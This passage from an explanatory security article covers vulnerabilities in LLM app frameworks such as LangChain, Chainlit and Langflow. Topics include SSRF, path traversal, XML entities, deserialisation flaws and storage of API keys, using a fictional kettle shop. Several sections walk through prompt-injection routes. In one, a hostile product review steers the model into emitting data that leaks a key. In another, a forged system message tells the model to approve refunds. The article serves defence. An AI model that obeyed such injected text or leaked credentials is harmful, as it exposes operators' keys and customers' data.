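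Amazon's cloud has a metadata service at an internal address that is especially attractive to attackers, because it gives each server temporary credentials for other resources, such as file storage. The older version of the service answers any simple request, so an attacker could have used the Chainlit flaw to fetch the credentials. The newer version requires a special header, which the attacker couldn't add.

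Zaban and Shani confirmed the flaws in internet-facing applications run by large companies, but they don't report any attacks by criminals. Chainlit released the fix in version 2.9.4 on 24 December 2025, nearly four weeks before the CVE records appeared. One of those records, MITRE's *Chainlit &lt; 2.9.4 Arbitrary File Read via /project/element*, lists the same version.

### Loaders that fetch addresses from a stranger's file

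The SSRF attack on Chainlit required someone to send requests to the server. Document loaders, which fill a RAG index, can also trigger SSRF without anyone attacking the application directly. Shen and colleagues use LangChain's SitemapLoader as their example.

A sitemap is a file that lists a website's pages. SitemapLoader collects every page address in it. If the sitemap points to other sitemaps, the loader opens those and collects their addresses in the same way. It then fetches all the pages and adds their text to the index. In the code that Shen and colleagues examined, the loader never checked where the addresses led.

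Suppose the kettle shop indexes a manufacturer's help pages, and an attacker gains control of the manufacturer's website. The attacker adds the address of the shop's internal staff directory to the website's sitemap. The directory is on the shop's private network, so the attacker can't open it directly, but the loader runs on the shop's server and indexes it along with the help pages. Later the attacker signs in as a customer and asks who works at the shop, and the assistant can answer from the directory.

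The attacker has to know or guess the internal address, and the page has to open without a login. But the fetch happens during a routine update, perhaps weeks before anyone asks the question. Shen and colleagues expect this delay to make such attacks harder to investigate. A hostile sitemap can also list itself as another sitemap, so that the loader opens it repeatedly until the program stalls or crashes.

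SSRF still occurs in agents too. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) triggered 44 flaws, including path traversal and SSRF, in five widely used coding agents. They describe an SSRF case in the agent Aider in detail.

A developer can fix a loader like this by restricting it to a list of permitted sites. Comparing site names isn't enough, because whoever owns a name can point it at a private IP address. The loader should look up the name's IP address, refuse it if it's private, and otherwise connect to the address it just checked. It has to repeat these steps for every redirect.

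### XML files that pull in other files

Some document formats allow a file to include the contents of another file. XML, a text format that many programs use to export data, lets an author define an entity, which is a short name that stands for longer text. An author can define `warranty` once, for example, and use it throughout a document. For an external entity, the author gives a file path or web address, and the program that parses the XML fetches the text from there. Some parsers do this unless the developer turns it off.

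CVE-2025-6984 is a flaw of this kind in LangChain's loader for files exported from the note-taking program Evernote. Suppose the kettle shop imports notes from a supplier whose file defines `warranty` as the contents of `/srv/kettle/settings.json` and uses it in a note about guarantees. When the loader parses the note, it inserts the settings, including the payment key. The note goes into the index, and a customer who asks about guarantees may get the key in the reply.

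Checking the supplied file name wouldn't prevent this attack, because the loader opens the file that the shop gave it and the parser opens the settings file afterwards. If the external entity holds a web address instead of a path, the parser makes a request from inside the shop's network, so the same flaw also allows SSRF. The attack can't read every file, because characters with a special meaning in XML can make the parser fail. Switching off external entities in the parser fixes the flaw, and few imported notes are likely to need them.

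### Checking that a path stays inside its folder

Rejecting any name that contains `..` prevents only some path traversal. In the kettle shop's table, it would block two of the four harmful names but allow the absolute path and the symbolic link, which don't contain `..`.

The search can also miss dots. A web address may encode a dot as a percent sign followed by a number, and a program that searches before decoding won't find it. Some programs delete `../` from the name instead of rejecting the name, but the characters on either side can then join to form a new `../`. The rule also blocks harmless names, such as `old..new.txt`.

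A sound check works out which file the name leads to and then tests whether that file is inside the permitted folder. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
root = Path("/srv/kettle/templates").resolve()
target = (root / supplied_name).resolve()

if not target.is_relative_to(root):
    raise ValueError("The file is outside the template folder")

text = target.read_text()
```

The `resolve` function follows every `..` and symbolic link in a path and returns an absolute path. For the name `../settings.json`, `target` becomes `/srv/kettle/settings.json`, which isn't inside `/srv/kettle/templates`, so the program stops. It also stops for the absolute path and for `latest/receipt-1042.txt`, whose real location is in `uploads`. It accepts `../templates/returns.txt`, which leads out of the folder and back into it. The program also resolves the permitted folder, because otherwise a symbolic link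 in that folder's path would make it reject legitimate files.

The test has to compare whole path segments. If it only checked whether the text of `target` begins with `/srv/kettle/templates`, it would also accept `/srv/kettle/templates-staff/discounts.txt`, which is in a different directory.

LangChain's own code contained this error. In June 2026 GitHub published another advisory for the library, listed by OSV as *Path traversal and sandbox escape in LangChain file-search middleware and loaders* (2026). Some checks compared only the beginning of a path's text, so they accepted neighbouring folders with longer names. Some configuration loaders followed symbolic links out of the permitted folder.

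The advisory also covers a component that lets an agent search a folder. The component checked the folder where the search began, but not the search pattern or the real location of each match. The model can supply a pattern that matches many files, so the program has to apply the containment test to every result. LangChain rated these flaws medium severity, with a score of 5.1, and fixed them in langchain 1.3.9 and langchain-anthropic 1.4.6. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

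The March repair made the prompt loader reject absolute paths and `..`, which would block three of the four harmful names in the table but not the symbolic link. The June advisory lists different packages, so it is hard to tell whether it concerns the same loader. Someone who can only supply a configuration can't create a link on the server, so they would need a useful link to exist already or another way to put one there, such as an agent that writes files or unpacks archives.

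If outsiders can change the folder, an attacker might get around even a correct path check by replacing a subfolder with a symbolic link in the short time between the program testing the path and opening the file. To prevent this, the developer needs protection from the operating system, for instance by running the file tool in a container that holds only the permitted folder.

Even a perfect containment check may not be enough, because all the shop's customers upload their receipts to `uploads`. Dana could still use the receipt tool to open a stranger's receipt by typing its name, so the tool also needs the allowlist of Dana's own uploads.

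## How can loading saved data reveal keys or create unwanted objects?

When LangChain fixed its old prompt loader, it told developers to switch to `load()` and `loads()`, which rebuild saved objects without opening any files. Those functions had been part of a more severe flaw, CVE-2025-68664. Until December 2025, LangChain could treat untrusted data as one of its own saved objects, and could read an API key from the environment while rebuilding it.

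### How a program saves an object

A running program holds its data in memory as objects. Each object belongs to a class, which determines its fields and what it can do. The kettle shop's assistant might hold Dana's question as an object of LangChain's class `HumanMessage`, with the words in a field called `content`. Objects disappear when the program stops, so the assistant has to serialise an object to keep it or send it to another program.

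Saved data is often stored as JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. A dictionary is a set of named values, such as `{"order": 1042}`. JSON has no built-in way to record that a dictionary was once a `HumanMessage` object, so LangChain writes the object as a dictionary with the key `lc`. The loader treats a dictionary in which `lc` is 1 as a saved LangChain object.

Two more fields, `type` and `id`, control what the loader does. If `type` is "constructor", the loader creates an object of the class named in `id`, using arguments from the saved data. If `type` is "secret", the loader looks up the secret named in `id` and inserts its value in place of the reference. This lets LangChain keep keys out of saved files by saving the name of an environment variable instead of the key itself.

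The functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` do the saving, to JSON text and to a dictionary respectively. `loads()` and `load()` do the reverse.

### One dictionary's round trip

An application's data also contains ordinary dictionaries, such as order records and notes about a message. If one of these had a key called `lc`, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` copied it unchanged, so the loader could not distinguish it from a real saved object.

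This toy serialiser has the same design, with `shop` as its marker instead of `lc`. It handles only secrets and dictionaries:

```python
def save(value):
    if isinstance(value, Secret):
        return {"shop": "secret", "name": value.name}
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        saved = {key: save(item) for key, item in value.items()}
        if "shop" in value:                     # the repair
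            saved = {"shop": "plain", "data": saved}
        return saved
    return value

def load(value):
    if not isinstance(value, dict):
        return value
    if value.get("shop") == "secret":
        return os.environ[value["name"]]
    if value.get("shop") == "plain":            # the repair
        value = value["data"]
    return {key: load(item) for key, item in value.items()}
```

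Suppose a stranger gets a dictionary with the marker into the data that the program saves:

| Stage | Ordinary dictionary | Stranger's dictionary, without the repair | Stranger's dictionary, with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving | `{"order": 1042}` | `{"shop": "secret", "name": "DB_PASSWORD"}` | `{"shop": "secret", "name": "DB_PASSWORD"}` |
| Saved form | `{"order": 1042}` | `{"shop": "secret", "name": "DB_PASSWORD"}` | `{"shop": "plain", "data": {"shop": "secret", "name": "DB_PASSWORD"}}` |
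| After loading | `{"order": 1042}` | The database password | `{"shop": "secret", "name": "DB_PASSWORD"}` |

The repair is a form of escaping, which means marking data so that a program won't read it as an instruction. `save` wraps any dictionary that contains the marker, even one that already looks wrapped, so faking the wrapper doesn't help the stranger. LangChain's repair also wraps dictionaries that contain its marker.

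Yarden Porat, who reported the bug, described finding it in an account published by the security company Cyata (2025). Porat first worked out what an attacker could do by controlling the loader's input. Finding a way to control that input took much longer, because the mistake was a missing step in the saving code. The mistake had been there for two and a half years.

### Reading an environment variable

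The simplest attack used the "secret" type. According to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the loader would read environment variables if its `secrets_from_env` setting was on, as it was by default.

The attacker also had to know the variable's name, which is rarely difficult because many developers use the standard names that model companies recommend in their documentation. Getting the value back was harder. The loader put the key into the program's data where the dictionary had been, so the attacker needed the program to display that data or pass it on. For instance, the model might repeat the key in a reply if it became part of the message history, but a customer would not see it if it only went into a log that the shop's staff read.

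Turning off `secrets_from_env` doesn't disable every secret lookup. Regardless of that setting, the loader code that Tokarev reproduces first checks `secrets_map`, a list of secrets that the developer can pass to the loader. Developers who use `secrets_map` instead of the environment lookup should include only the secrets that the saved object needs.

### Creating permitted objects

With the "constructor" type, the attacker could make LangChain create an object with arguments the attacker chose. The loader already had an allowlist limiting which classes it accepted. The advisory describes the list as covering classes in `langchain_core`, `langchain` and `langchain_community`. According to Cyata, the default list also covered packages for particular model companies, such as `langchain_openai` and `langchain_aws`. Porat's attack used a class from `langchain_aws`, so the advisory's description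 seems incomplete.

Creating an object runs its constructor, the code that sets it up. Most constructors on the list only store their arguments, so an attacker gained little from them. Porat found an exception in `ChatBedrockConverse`, which connects to Amazon's model service and sends a web request as soon as a program creates it. The saved data determined where the request went, so this was a form of SSRF.

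It also gave the attacker a way to retrieve the key. One request header contained an Amazon credential, and the attacker could use the "secret" type to fill that header from any environment variable, including ones unrelated to Amazon. The server would then send the key to an address the attacker chose, even if the attacker never saw a reply from the model.

The attack worked only if `secrets_from_env` was on, the Amazon package was installed, and the server was free to connect to outside addresses. If the kettle shop allowed its server to contact only its model provider and its payment service, the request would fail. Porat warned that other classes on the list might also be useful to an attacker.

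### Rendering a template

The allowlist included `PromptTemplate`, LangChain's class for text with blanks. The class accepts several formats, including Jinja2, a template language that programmers often use for web pages. A Jinja2 template can contain expressions as well as blanks, and the program evaluates the expressions when it renders (fills in) the template.

Loading such a template only creates the object, so the attack worked only if the application then rendered the template. Porat looked for a way to run code through `loads()` alone and didn't find one, though Cyata suspects one may exist.

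Both Cyata and the December advisory warn that rendering a Jinja2 template can run arbitrary Python code. This would have been difficult in recent versions, because LangChain renders these templates in a sandbox that restricts what their expressions can do. An earlier advisory, copied by the package-tracking site DepScope, says version 1.0.7 of langchain-core tightened the sandbox so that templates could look up simple variables but couldn't use objects' attributes or methods. From that version on, an attacker would also have needed a way to escape the tighter sandbox, and neither Cyata nor the December advisory describes one.

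Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the flaw allows remote attackers to run arbitrary code. Red Hat's score doesn't fit that description, because it is based on a low effect on integrity and none on availability. Someone who can run any code on a server can usually alter its data and shut it down. The public evidence supports the claim that attackers can steal keys and create certain objects, but it supports code execution only under further conditions that nobody has shown to be common.

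### How a stranger's text becomes a dictionary

If Dana typed a marked dictionary into the chat window, it would not trigger the flaw. The program would receive her message as a string, and LangChain saves and loads strings as strings, whatever characters they contain. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs some part of the program to turn text into an actual dictionary.

Programs built around models do this often. When a model calls a tool, it writes the arguments as JSON text, and the library converts that text into a dictionary. LangChain's message objects also store structured details that came with the model's reply, in fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. According to the advisory, these fields are the most common route for an attack, because prompt injection can influence their contents.

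In the kettle shop, the attack might begin with a hostile product review. The program retrieves the review, and the model follows the instructions in it and produces a marked dictionary, which ends up in `additional_kwargs`. The shop's page shows customers what the assistant is doing while it works. The program produces these updates with the older "v1" version of LangChain's `astream_events` function, which saves and reloads data internally. During the reload, the loader finds the marker and puts the key into the data. The shop's developer never called `dumps()` or `loads()` and might not know that LangChain was using them.

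The evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence for the bug itself. The code samples in the advisory and in Tokarev's report start with the dictionary already in place, so they show that saving and reloading it leaks a key, but not that a model will produce it in the right field. Porat wrote that a single text prompt could trigger an exploit, but Cyata withheld the working exploit to give companies time to update. How easily a prompt can do this probably depends on the model and on the package that converts its replies, since a model doesn't normally write its own metadata.

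Tokarev compares the flaw to Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in the logging library Log4j. In both cases, a marker in untrusted data made a program treat the data as an instruction. But with Log4Shell, an ordinary string written to an application's log could lead directly to remote code execution. Far fewer inputs could trigger the LangChain flaw because it needed a dictionary.

The advisory lists 12 ways in which an application could be exposed. Several are ordinary features that save and reload data without the developer asking for it:

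- `astream_events` version "v1" and `astream_log` report an agent's progress. Version "v2" of `astream_events` is not affected.
- `RunnableWithMessageHistory` keeps earlier messages so that the model can refer to them.
- The caches in the langchain-community package store a model's replies for reuse.

Others load documents, shared prompts or records of earlier runs, and are dangerous if an outsider can write to where the application stores this data. Cyata advises developers to update even if they can't find any of these features in their code, because LangChain's internal code paths are complex enough that a quick review could miss one.

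### What the December repair changed

LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. As well as adding the missing escape, it made the loader stricter in three ways:

- A new setting, `allowed_objects`, limits which classes the loader may create. Its default is "core".
- `secrets_from_env` is off unless the developer turns it on.
- The loader rejects Jinja2 templates by default.

The escape protects only data saved by the repaired code. If the kettle shop loads a prompt from a supplier's file, the supplier can write the saved form by hand, marker included, and `dumps()` never wraps it. Only the stricter loader protects the shop in that case. The loader also matters for old data, because a marked dictionary saved before the update is still in the cache without a wrapper.

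The advisory gives conflicting accounts of what "core" permits. One passage limits it to objects within langchain-core, while another promises that classes from partner packages, such as `ChatOpenAI`, will load without any changes. Developers can avoid the question by listing the classes they need, which is also what LangChain recommends. If the shop's program reloads only messages from customers and replies from the model, its list needs just two classes:

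```python
messages = load(
    saved_messages,
    allowed_objects=[HumanMessage, AIMessage],
    secrets_from_env=False,
)
```

This list would stop the loader from creating the Amazon class or a template, even if an attacker got a marked dictionary past the escape.

Developers also have to check the version of langchain-core, which contains the vulnerable code. The CVE record, as copied by GCVE (2025), names the product as "langchain" but gives langchain-core's version numbers. *CVE-2025-68664*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists both packages with those same numbers. The two packages have separate version numbers, so a recent langchain doesn't prove that the installed langchain-core is recent.

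### Two scores and several discoverers

GitHub and Red Hat scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while NVD's assessment, published on 13 January 2026, scored it 8.2 (high). The assessments differ only on what CVSS calls scope, which is whether an attack on the faulty component also harms systems outside that component's control. GitHub judged that it does, and NVD disagreed. Both positions are reasonable, because the loader reads keys from its own process but those keys give access to accounts elsewhere.

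The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the CVE record on 24 December 2025 that a demonstration of the attack was public and that attackers could automate it. It described the technical impact as "partial", which again doesn't fit Red Hat's description of full code execution.

Tokarev's report presents the vulnerability as one of three that Cyera discovered, but the advisory credits Porat with the escaping bug. It credits Tokarev and a researcher with the username 0xn3va with findings that led to the stricter loader. Porat reported the bug through huntr on 4 December 2025, and LangChain paid a bounty of $4,000. Its largest bounty until then had been $125.

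### The JavaScript edition

LangChain's JavaScript edition uses the same marker and had nearly the same bug, CVE-2025-68665. JavaScript programs commonly turn an object into text with the built-in function `JSON.stringify()`, which calls the object's `toJSON()` method if it has one. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* explains that LangChain's `toJSON()` method didn't escape marked dictionaries inside an object's saved arguments. Those arguments include `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, which also carry the attack in Python.

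The loader read environment variables only if `secretsFromEnv` was true, and it could create only classes listed in the application's import maps. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) gives a score of 8.6 and lists versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the JavaScript package `@langchain/core` as fixed. Version 0.3.80 of the Python package is still vulnerable, because the Python fix came in 0.3.81.

Cyata says that the JavaScript advisory resulted from Porat's report. Both editions probably had the same flaw because they share a saved format that puts LangChain's marker in the same place as users' data. Any program that writes this format must escape user data that could be mistaken for the marker.

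### The loader needed more repairs in 2026

The December defaults applied only to code that relied on them. Some older parts of LangChain instead called `load()` with `allowed_objects` set to "all", which permitted every class on LangChain's full list. GitHub published an advisory about this flaw, CVE-2026-44843, in May 2026, and OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reproduces it. The flaw affected `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log` and version "v1" of `astream_events`, all of which had been on the December list.

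An application was exposed only if it accepted structured input such as JSON from outsiders, didn't check that input against a fixed format, kept the attacker's dictionaries in LangChain's data, and used one of the three features. The kettle shop's chat window would be safe if the program turned each message into plain text before passing it to LangChain, but a web address that accepted a whole JSON object from a customer's browser might be exposed.

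Attackers could exploit even harmless-looking classes. An attacker could make LangChain create a `SystemMessage`, the class it uses for the developer's standing instructions, and `RunnableWithMessageHistory` might then save it as part of the conversation. In the kettle shop, the forged message could contain an instruction to approve refunds, and the model would receive it again in later turns. A search for dangerous constructors wouldn't find this attack, because the message's constructor only stores text.

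The same release fixed a gap in the December escape. The function that recognised LangChain's own secret markers, `_is_lc_secret`, could let an attacker's constructor dictionary avoid the wrapper, and the loader would then treat the dictionary as a real object again. Porat reported this gap too, and another researcher reported something similar.

OSV lists langchain-core 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 as the fixed versions and gives a severity score of 8.2. Version 1.3.3 also includes the fix for path traversal in the prompt loader, but teams on the 0.3 series need 0.3.86 for that.

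In its March advisory for the old prompt loader, LangChain recommended `load()` and `loads()`, partly because they used an allowlist. But in its May advisory, LangChain described both as beta functions and told developers to use them only for saved objects from trusted storage, never for requests, tool inputs or chat messages. It also began retiring the three older features and announced that future versions would require developers to specify which classes they want.

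Another flaw from 2026 involved shared prompts. LangSmith, LangChain's paid suite, has a public hub where people publish prompts, and a program can download one by giving its owner and name. The prompt may contain saved objects and model settings. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-45134, the LangSmith library rebuilt these objects without warning developers that a stranger had written them.

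An attacker could obtain private data without an escaping bug, because a published prompt may legitimately include the address of the model's server. A hostile prompt could direct an application's requests to the attacker, including the customer's question, any retrieved documents and the API key. The advisory recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration" and reviewing them as carefully as code. A similar danger existed in `load_chain` two years earlier.

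From version 0.8.0 in Python and 0.6.0 in JavaScript, the LangSmith library blocks downloads of another owner's public prompts unless the developer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Prompts from the developer's own organisation still load without this option, so an attacker who steals a LangSmith key from someone in that organisation could change one of its prompts and the application would load the changed version.

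### Pickle can run code while it loads

LangChain's JSON format limits an attacker to the actions that the loader supports, but pickle, Python's built-in format, has no such limit by default. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, which can include calling a function with particular arguments. To rebuild a date, for example, Python may call the date class with a year, month and day. An attacker can replace that with a call to a function that runs system commands, and Python will make the call during loading, before the program can inspect the result.

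LangChain used pickle for saved indexes from FAISS, a library that finds similar passages in a vector index. NVD's *CVE-2024-5998 Detail* confirms that `FAISS.deserialize_from_bytes` unpickled untrusted data, which could run commands on the server. If a manufacturer offered the kettle shop a ready-made index of its manuals, loading the file could give whoever prepared it the assistant's full rights, with no need for a marker or template.

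Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting langchain package* (2024) notes that the victim has to accept data from an outside source for the attack to work. An application that loads only indexes it built itself, from a folder that nobody else can change, isn't exposed.

The databases list different fixed versions. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) lists langchain-community before 0.2.4 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the langchain package before 0.2.9, and Snyk recommends langchain 0.2.10. Checking both packages against 0.2.10, the highest of these versions, avoids having to decide which database is right.

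Their scores also differ. INCIBE gives 7.8, while Tenable's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) gives 5.2 based on an attacker with physical access to the machine. The higher score is more realistic because the file can arrive over the internet.

An allowlist is harder to add to pickle than to LangChain's format. Python lets a developer restrict which functions and classes a pickle file may use, but a single permitted function that can run commands defeats the restriction. LangChain instead blocked the FAISS loader from unpickling files unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_deserialization`. The option makes the risk visible but doesn't make the file safer to load. LangGraph's serialiser for saved conversations also had an unsafe deserialisation flaw, CVE-2025-64439.

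Unsafe deserialisation still lets attackers run code remotely in newer AI software. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported such a flaw in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results so that a server can reuse them. Attackers could run code without logging in if the operator had made LMCache's multiprocess server reachable from other machines. The Hacker News reported that no fix existed, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.6 fixes the flaw.

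The kettle shop can avoid the risk from the manufacturer's index by asking for the manuals as plain text and building the index on its own server. This takes longer than loading a finished index, but Python doesn't execute the contents of a text file when it reads one. The manuals could still contain a prompt injection, so the model's output remains untrusted.

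## Why are API keys within reach of so many different flaws?

Most applications keep all their keys in the environment of one process, often with a second copy in a file. An attacker who can read files, load objects or run code can therefore reach the same keys by different routes. Fixing one flaw closes only one route, while moving the keys or limiting what each key can do also reduces the damage from undiscovered flaws.

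### Who can read an environment variable

All the code in the kettle shop's assistant, including every imported package, can read its environment variables. Python keeps them in one dictionary, `os.environ`, and has no way to restrict a variable to particular libraries.

Programs also pass their variables on. If the assistant starts a separate program to extract the text of a receipt, that program is a child process. According to Python's *subprocess* documentation, a child inherits its parent's environment unless the developer supplies a different one through `env`:

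```python
subprocess.run(["read-receipt", path])
subprocess.run(["read-receipt", path], env={"PATH": "/usr/bin"})
```

The first line gives the receipt reader every key the assistant has. The second gives it only `PATH`, which lists the folders where programs are installed.

On Linux, a program's environment variables appear in a file that other programs under the same account can normally read. The tutorial *Build a service* warns that crash reports and debugging tools may also copy the variables.

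The values usually come from a `.env` file or a container's settings. LangChain's deployment configuration has a field for the path of a `.env` file, and makes the variables available both while building the application and while running it. LangChain's command-line agent looks for a `.env` file in both the current folder and the user's home folder.

### Several routes to the same three keys

Suppose the kettle shop moves its receipts to cloud storage. Its `.env` file now holds the model key, the database password and a cloud token that gives access to every customer's receipts.

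An attacker can use a file-reading flaw like Chainlit's to open `.env` or Linux's copy of the environment variables, and LangChain's prompt loader could read the same keys from a JSON file. LangChain's object loader used to look up any of the three keys by name through its `secrets_from_env` setting. An attacker who can run code can print all the environment variables without knowing their names.

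Keys can also leak without any flaw in the framework. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. They searched the skills for credential handling, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake keys, and found 520 (3.1 percent) that leaked or stole credentials.

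Most of the leaks came from careless debugging. Of 1,371 issues in skills without malicious intent, 1,007 were statements that printed or logged a credential. In an ordinary program, the printed text might reach only a developer's screen, but agent frameworks often capture a script's output and give it to the model. A user may then be able to get the key by asking for it. The sample came from one marketplace and is weak evidence of how often LangChain applications leak keys, but the same leak can happen in any agent that sends its tools' output to a model.

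### Four places to keep the keys

In the kettle shop, the main program calls the model and uses the database, while the receipt tool needs only the cloud token. The shop could arrange them in four ways:

- **All keys in the environment:** The receipt tool runs as a child process and inherits all three keys.
- **Filtered environment:** The main program gives the tool only the cloud token, but both still run under the same account and can read the same files.
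- **Separate process:** The tool runs in its own container, under its own account, with the cloud token. The main program keeps the other two keys and can't read the tool's files.
- **Broker:** A separate service holds the permanent keys. It adds the model key to requests on their way out, and issues database and cloud tokens that expire after 15 minutes. It recognises each program by its account, and the programs keep their tokens in memory.

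The table shows which keys an attacker could get through different flaws. It assumes that a file-reading flaw has no limit on file types.

| Flaw | All keys in the environment | Filtered environment | Separate process | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool prints its environment in an error message | All three | Cloud token | Cloud token | None |
| The tool opens any file | All three | All three | Cloud token | None |
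| The tool runs an attacker's code | All three | All three | Cloud token | Temporary cloud tokens |
| The main program opens any file | All three | All three | Model key, database password | None |
| The main program loads a reference to a secret | All three | All three | Model key, database password | None |
| The main program runs an attacker's code | All three | All three | Model key, database password | Temporary database tokens |

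Filtering environment variables helps only in the first row. In the other rows, the attacker can open `.env`, or the main program still has all the keys. Filtering is worth doing because it takes one line of code and prevents accidental leaks, but it doesn't isolate the tool.

`LocalShellBackend`, a component of LangChain's Deep Agents library, lets an agent run commands on the developer's own machine. By default, those commands don't inherit the program's environment variables, but they can open any file the developer can, including any that contain API keys. LangChain warns in its reference page that path restrictions "provide NO security" once an agent has shell access. It recommends the component for local development and advises against using it on web servers.

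A related setting, `virtual_mode`, confines the file tools to one folder. LangChain's guide says it is off by default in `FilesystemBackend`, while the reference page says it is on by default in `LocalShellBackend`, which extends `FilesystemBackend`. Developers can set it themselves instead of relying on either page.

Separate processes help more, as long as the developer doesn't copy the keys back into them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. It lists files to leave out, including `.env`, private keys and the login files of cloud tools, Docker and package registries.

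### What a broker can't prevent

An attacker who runs code in the receipt tool can use a temporary token until it expires, and can ask the broker for another while the attack lasts. Fifteen minutes may be enough to download all the shop's receipts. For this reason, LangChain's *Sandboxes* guide tells developers never to put secrets inside a sandbox, even short-lived ones with narrow permissions. It recommends keeping authentication in tools outside the sandbox, or using a proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests.

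LangSmith offers such a proxy. Code in the sandbox sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the right one if the destination matches a rule. Some programs won't start without a key, so developers can give them a placeholder. For Amazon's cloud, LangChain describes an option where the proxy signs requests with renewable temporary credentials, so neither the sandbox nor the shop's settings need a permanent Amazon key. Docker also keeps the real key outside its sandboxes and gives the agent a placeholder.

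These proxies work on web requests. In LangSmith, a connection to a PostgreSQL database passes through unchanged, so the proxy can't add a password to it. If the kettle shop put its order lookup inside the sandbox, it would have to put the database password there too. The shop would do better to run the lookup outside and let the agent send it only an order number.

A proxy also doesn't stop an agent from sending out other data. Without an access rule, LangSmith's proxy lets a sandbox contact any public host on any port, though it blocks private addresses and cloud metadata services. By default, LangSmith limits organisations without an Enterprise plan to a list of permitted sites, but an agent can still send data to any site on that list.

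In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code inside its sandbox and looked for the keys with 16 probes. The code could read its 20 environment variables, but none held a recognisable secret. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code had no GitHub key. Requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive showed that the broker hadn't sent them the key.

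All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the test was small. It didn't cover redirects, where a permitted site sends the request on to another address, or attacks on a permitted site. One connector also didn't work, because the broker put the key in a header and the provider expected it in the web address.

The team also used its own judgement to rate eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the broker. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The second drop was small because a hijacked agent can still misuse those permissions through the broker. If the shop's cloud token allows deletion, the agent can ask the broker to delete receipts without seeing the token.

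The shop therefore also has to limit what each key can do. The receipt tool's token could permit reading but not deleting. Where a service supports it, the agent can use a separate token for each customer. LangChain offers a way to request these tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access to their accounts. An attacker who hijacked Dana's session would then have only Dana's access.

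### Builders and gateways hold many applications' keys

A visual builder such as Langflow collects keys from everyone who builds workflows on it. It needs the actual keys to run those workflows, so it can't store only a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of each key, the way websites do with passwords. Langflow encrypts the keys in its database and decrypts them when a workflow needs them.

The protection depends on where the encryption key is stored. According to 2024 documentation, Langflow generated a random key if the operator didn't supply one, and saved it in the installation directory. The default SQLite database was in the same directory. An attacker who exploited a file-reading flaw could take both files and decrypt the credentials. Encryption would still protect a copy of the database stored without the key, such as a backup on another machine.

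Langflow later advised setting a custom key, storing it in an environment variable or a secret manager, and replacing it regularly. The environment variable separates the key from the database, but an attacker who runs code inside Langflow can still read both. Attackers looked for environment variables and the key file in 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The Langflow Vulnerability Is Not the Story* (2026).

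Langflow's *Environment variables* page also includes a sample service file for systemd, the program that starts background services on many Linux machines. The sample has lines for Langflow's encryption key and administrator password. According to systemd's documentation, every account on the machine can read service files, and they are unsuitable for private keys. An operator who filled in the sample with real values would let any local program read the key and password.

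Deleting stolen keys from Langflow after a break-in doesn't cancel them with the companies that issued them, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication* page. The operator has to replace each key with its issuer, which first requires knowing whose keys Langflow held.

Gateways also concentrate keys. Anthropic's guide lists LiteLLM among the proxies that can keep keys away from an agent, but holding so many keys makes LiteLLM a valuable target. Tokarev reports that in March 2026 attackers put code that collected credentials into its Python package. Hosting platforms carry a similar risk. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications. It advised affected users to replace them, though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took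 every secret.

### The case for environment variables

Environment variables are still much better than writing keys into source code. They work in every common programming language, and a developer can use one key for testing and another for the live application without changing the program. Someone who copies the code doesn't get the keys unless the copy includes the `.env` file.

Hardcoded keys are common. The security company GitGuardian, whose figures Kenney and colleagues cite, found 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, though this vendor count doesn't show how many of the keys worked. Published keys are also hard to withdraw. Chen and colleagues found that keys developers had removed from their own repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies.

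Scanners can miss such keys. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested their own scanner against general-purpose ones on a small benchmark they had built. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, found one of the benchmark's 12 credential flaws.

Developers have long disagreed about whether environment variables are safe enough for secrets. On a systemd mailing list in 2018, Marek Howard argued that other programs under the same account can read them, but that those programs can also read a password file in the user's home folder. Poettering (2018), in *Environment-variable security?*, replied that programs pass environment variables to their child processes by default and that "almost nothing in this world sanitizes env vars". Both are right about the mechanism, but Howard's argument is strongest for a program that starts only child processes it trusts, which an agent running downloaded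 skills or model-written commands does not do.

systemd's own alternative gives each service its secrets as files that only the service's account can read. It can encrypt the stored copies with a key tied to a security chip in the machine, so a thief who copies the disk can't decrypt them elsewhere. This avoids automatic inheritance and improves on an encryption key kept beside the database. But systemd decrypts the secrets when the service starts, and a file-reading flaw in the assistant could open them just as it could open `.env`.

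## How does conversation history leak?

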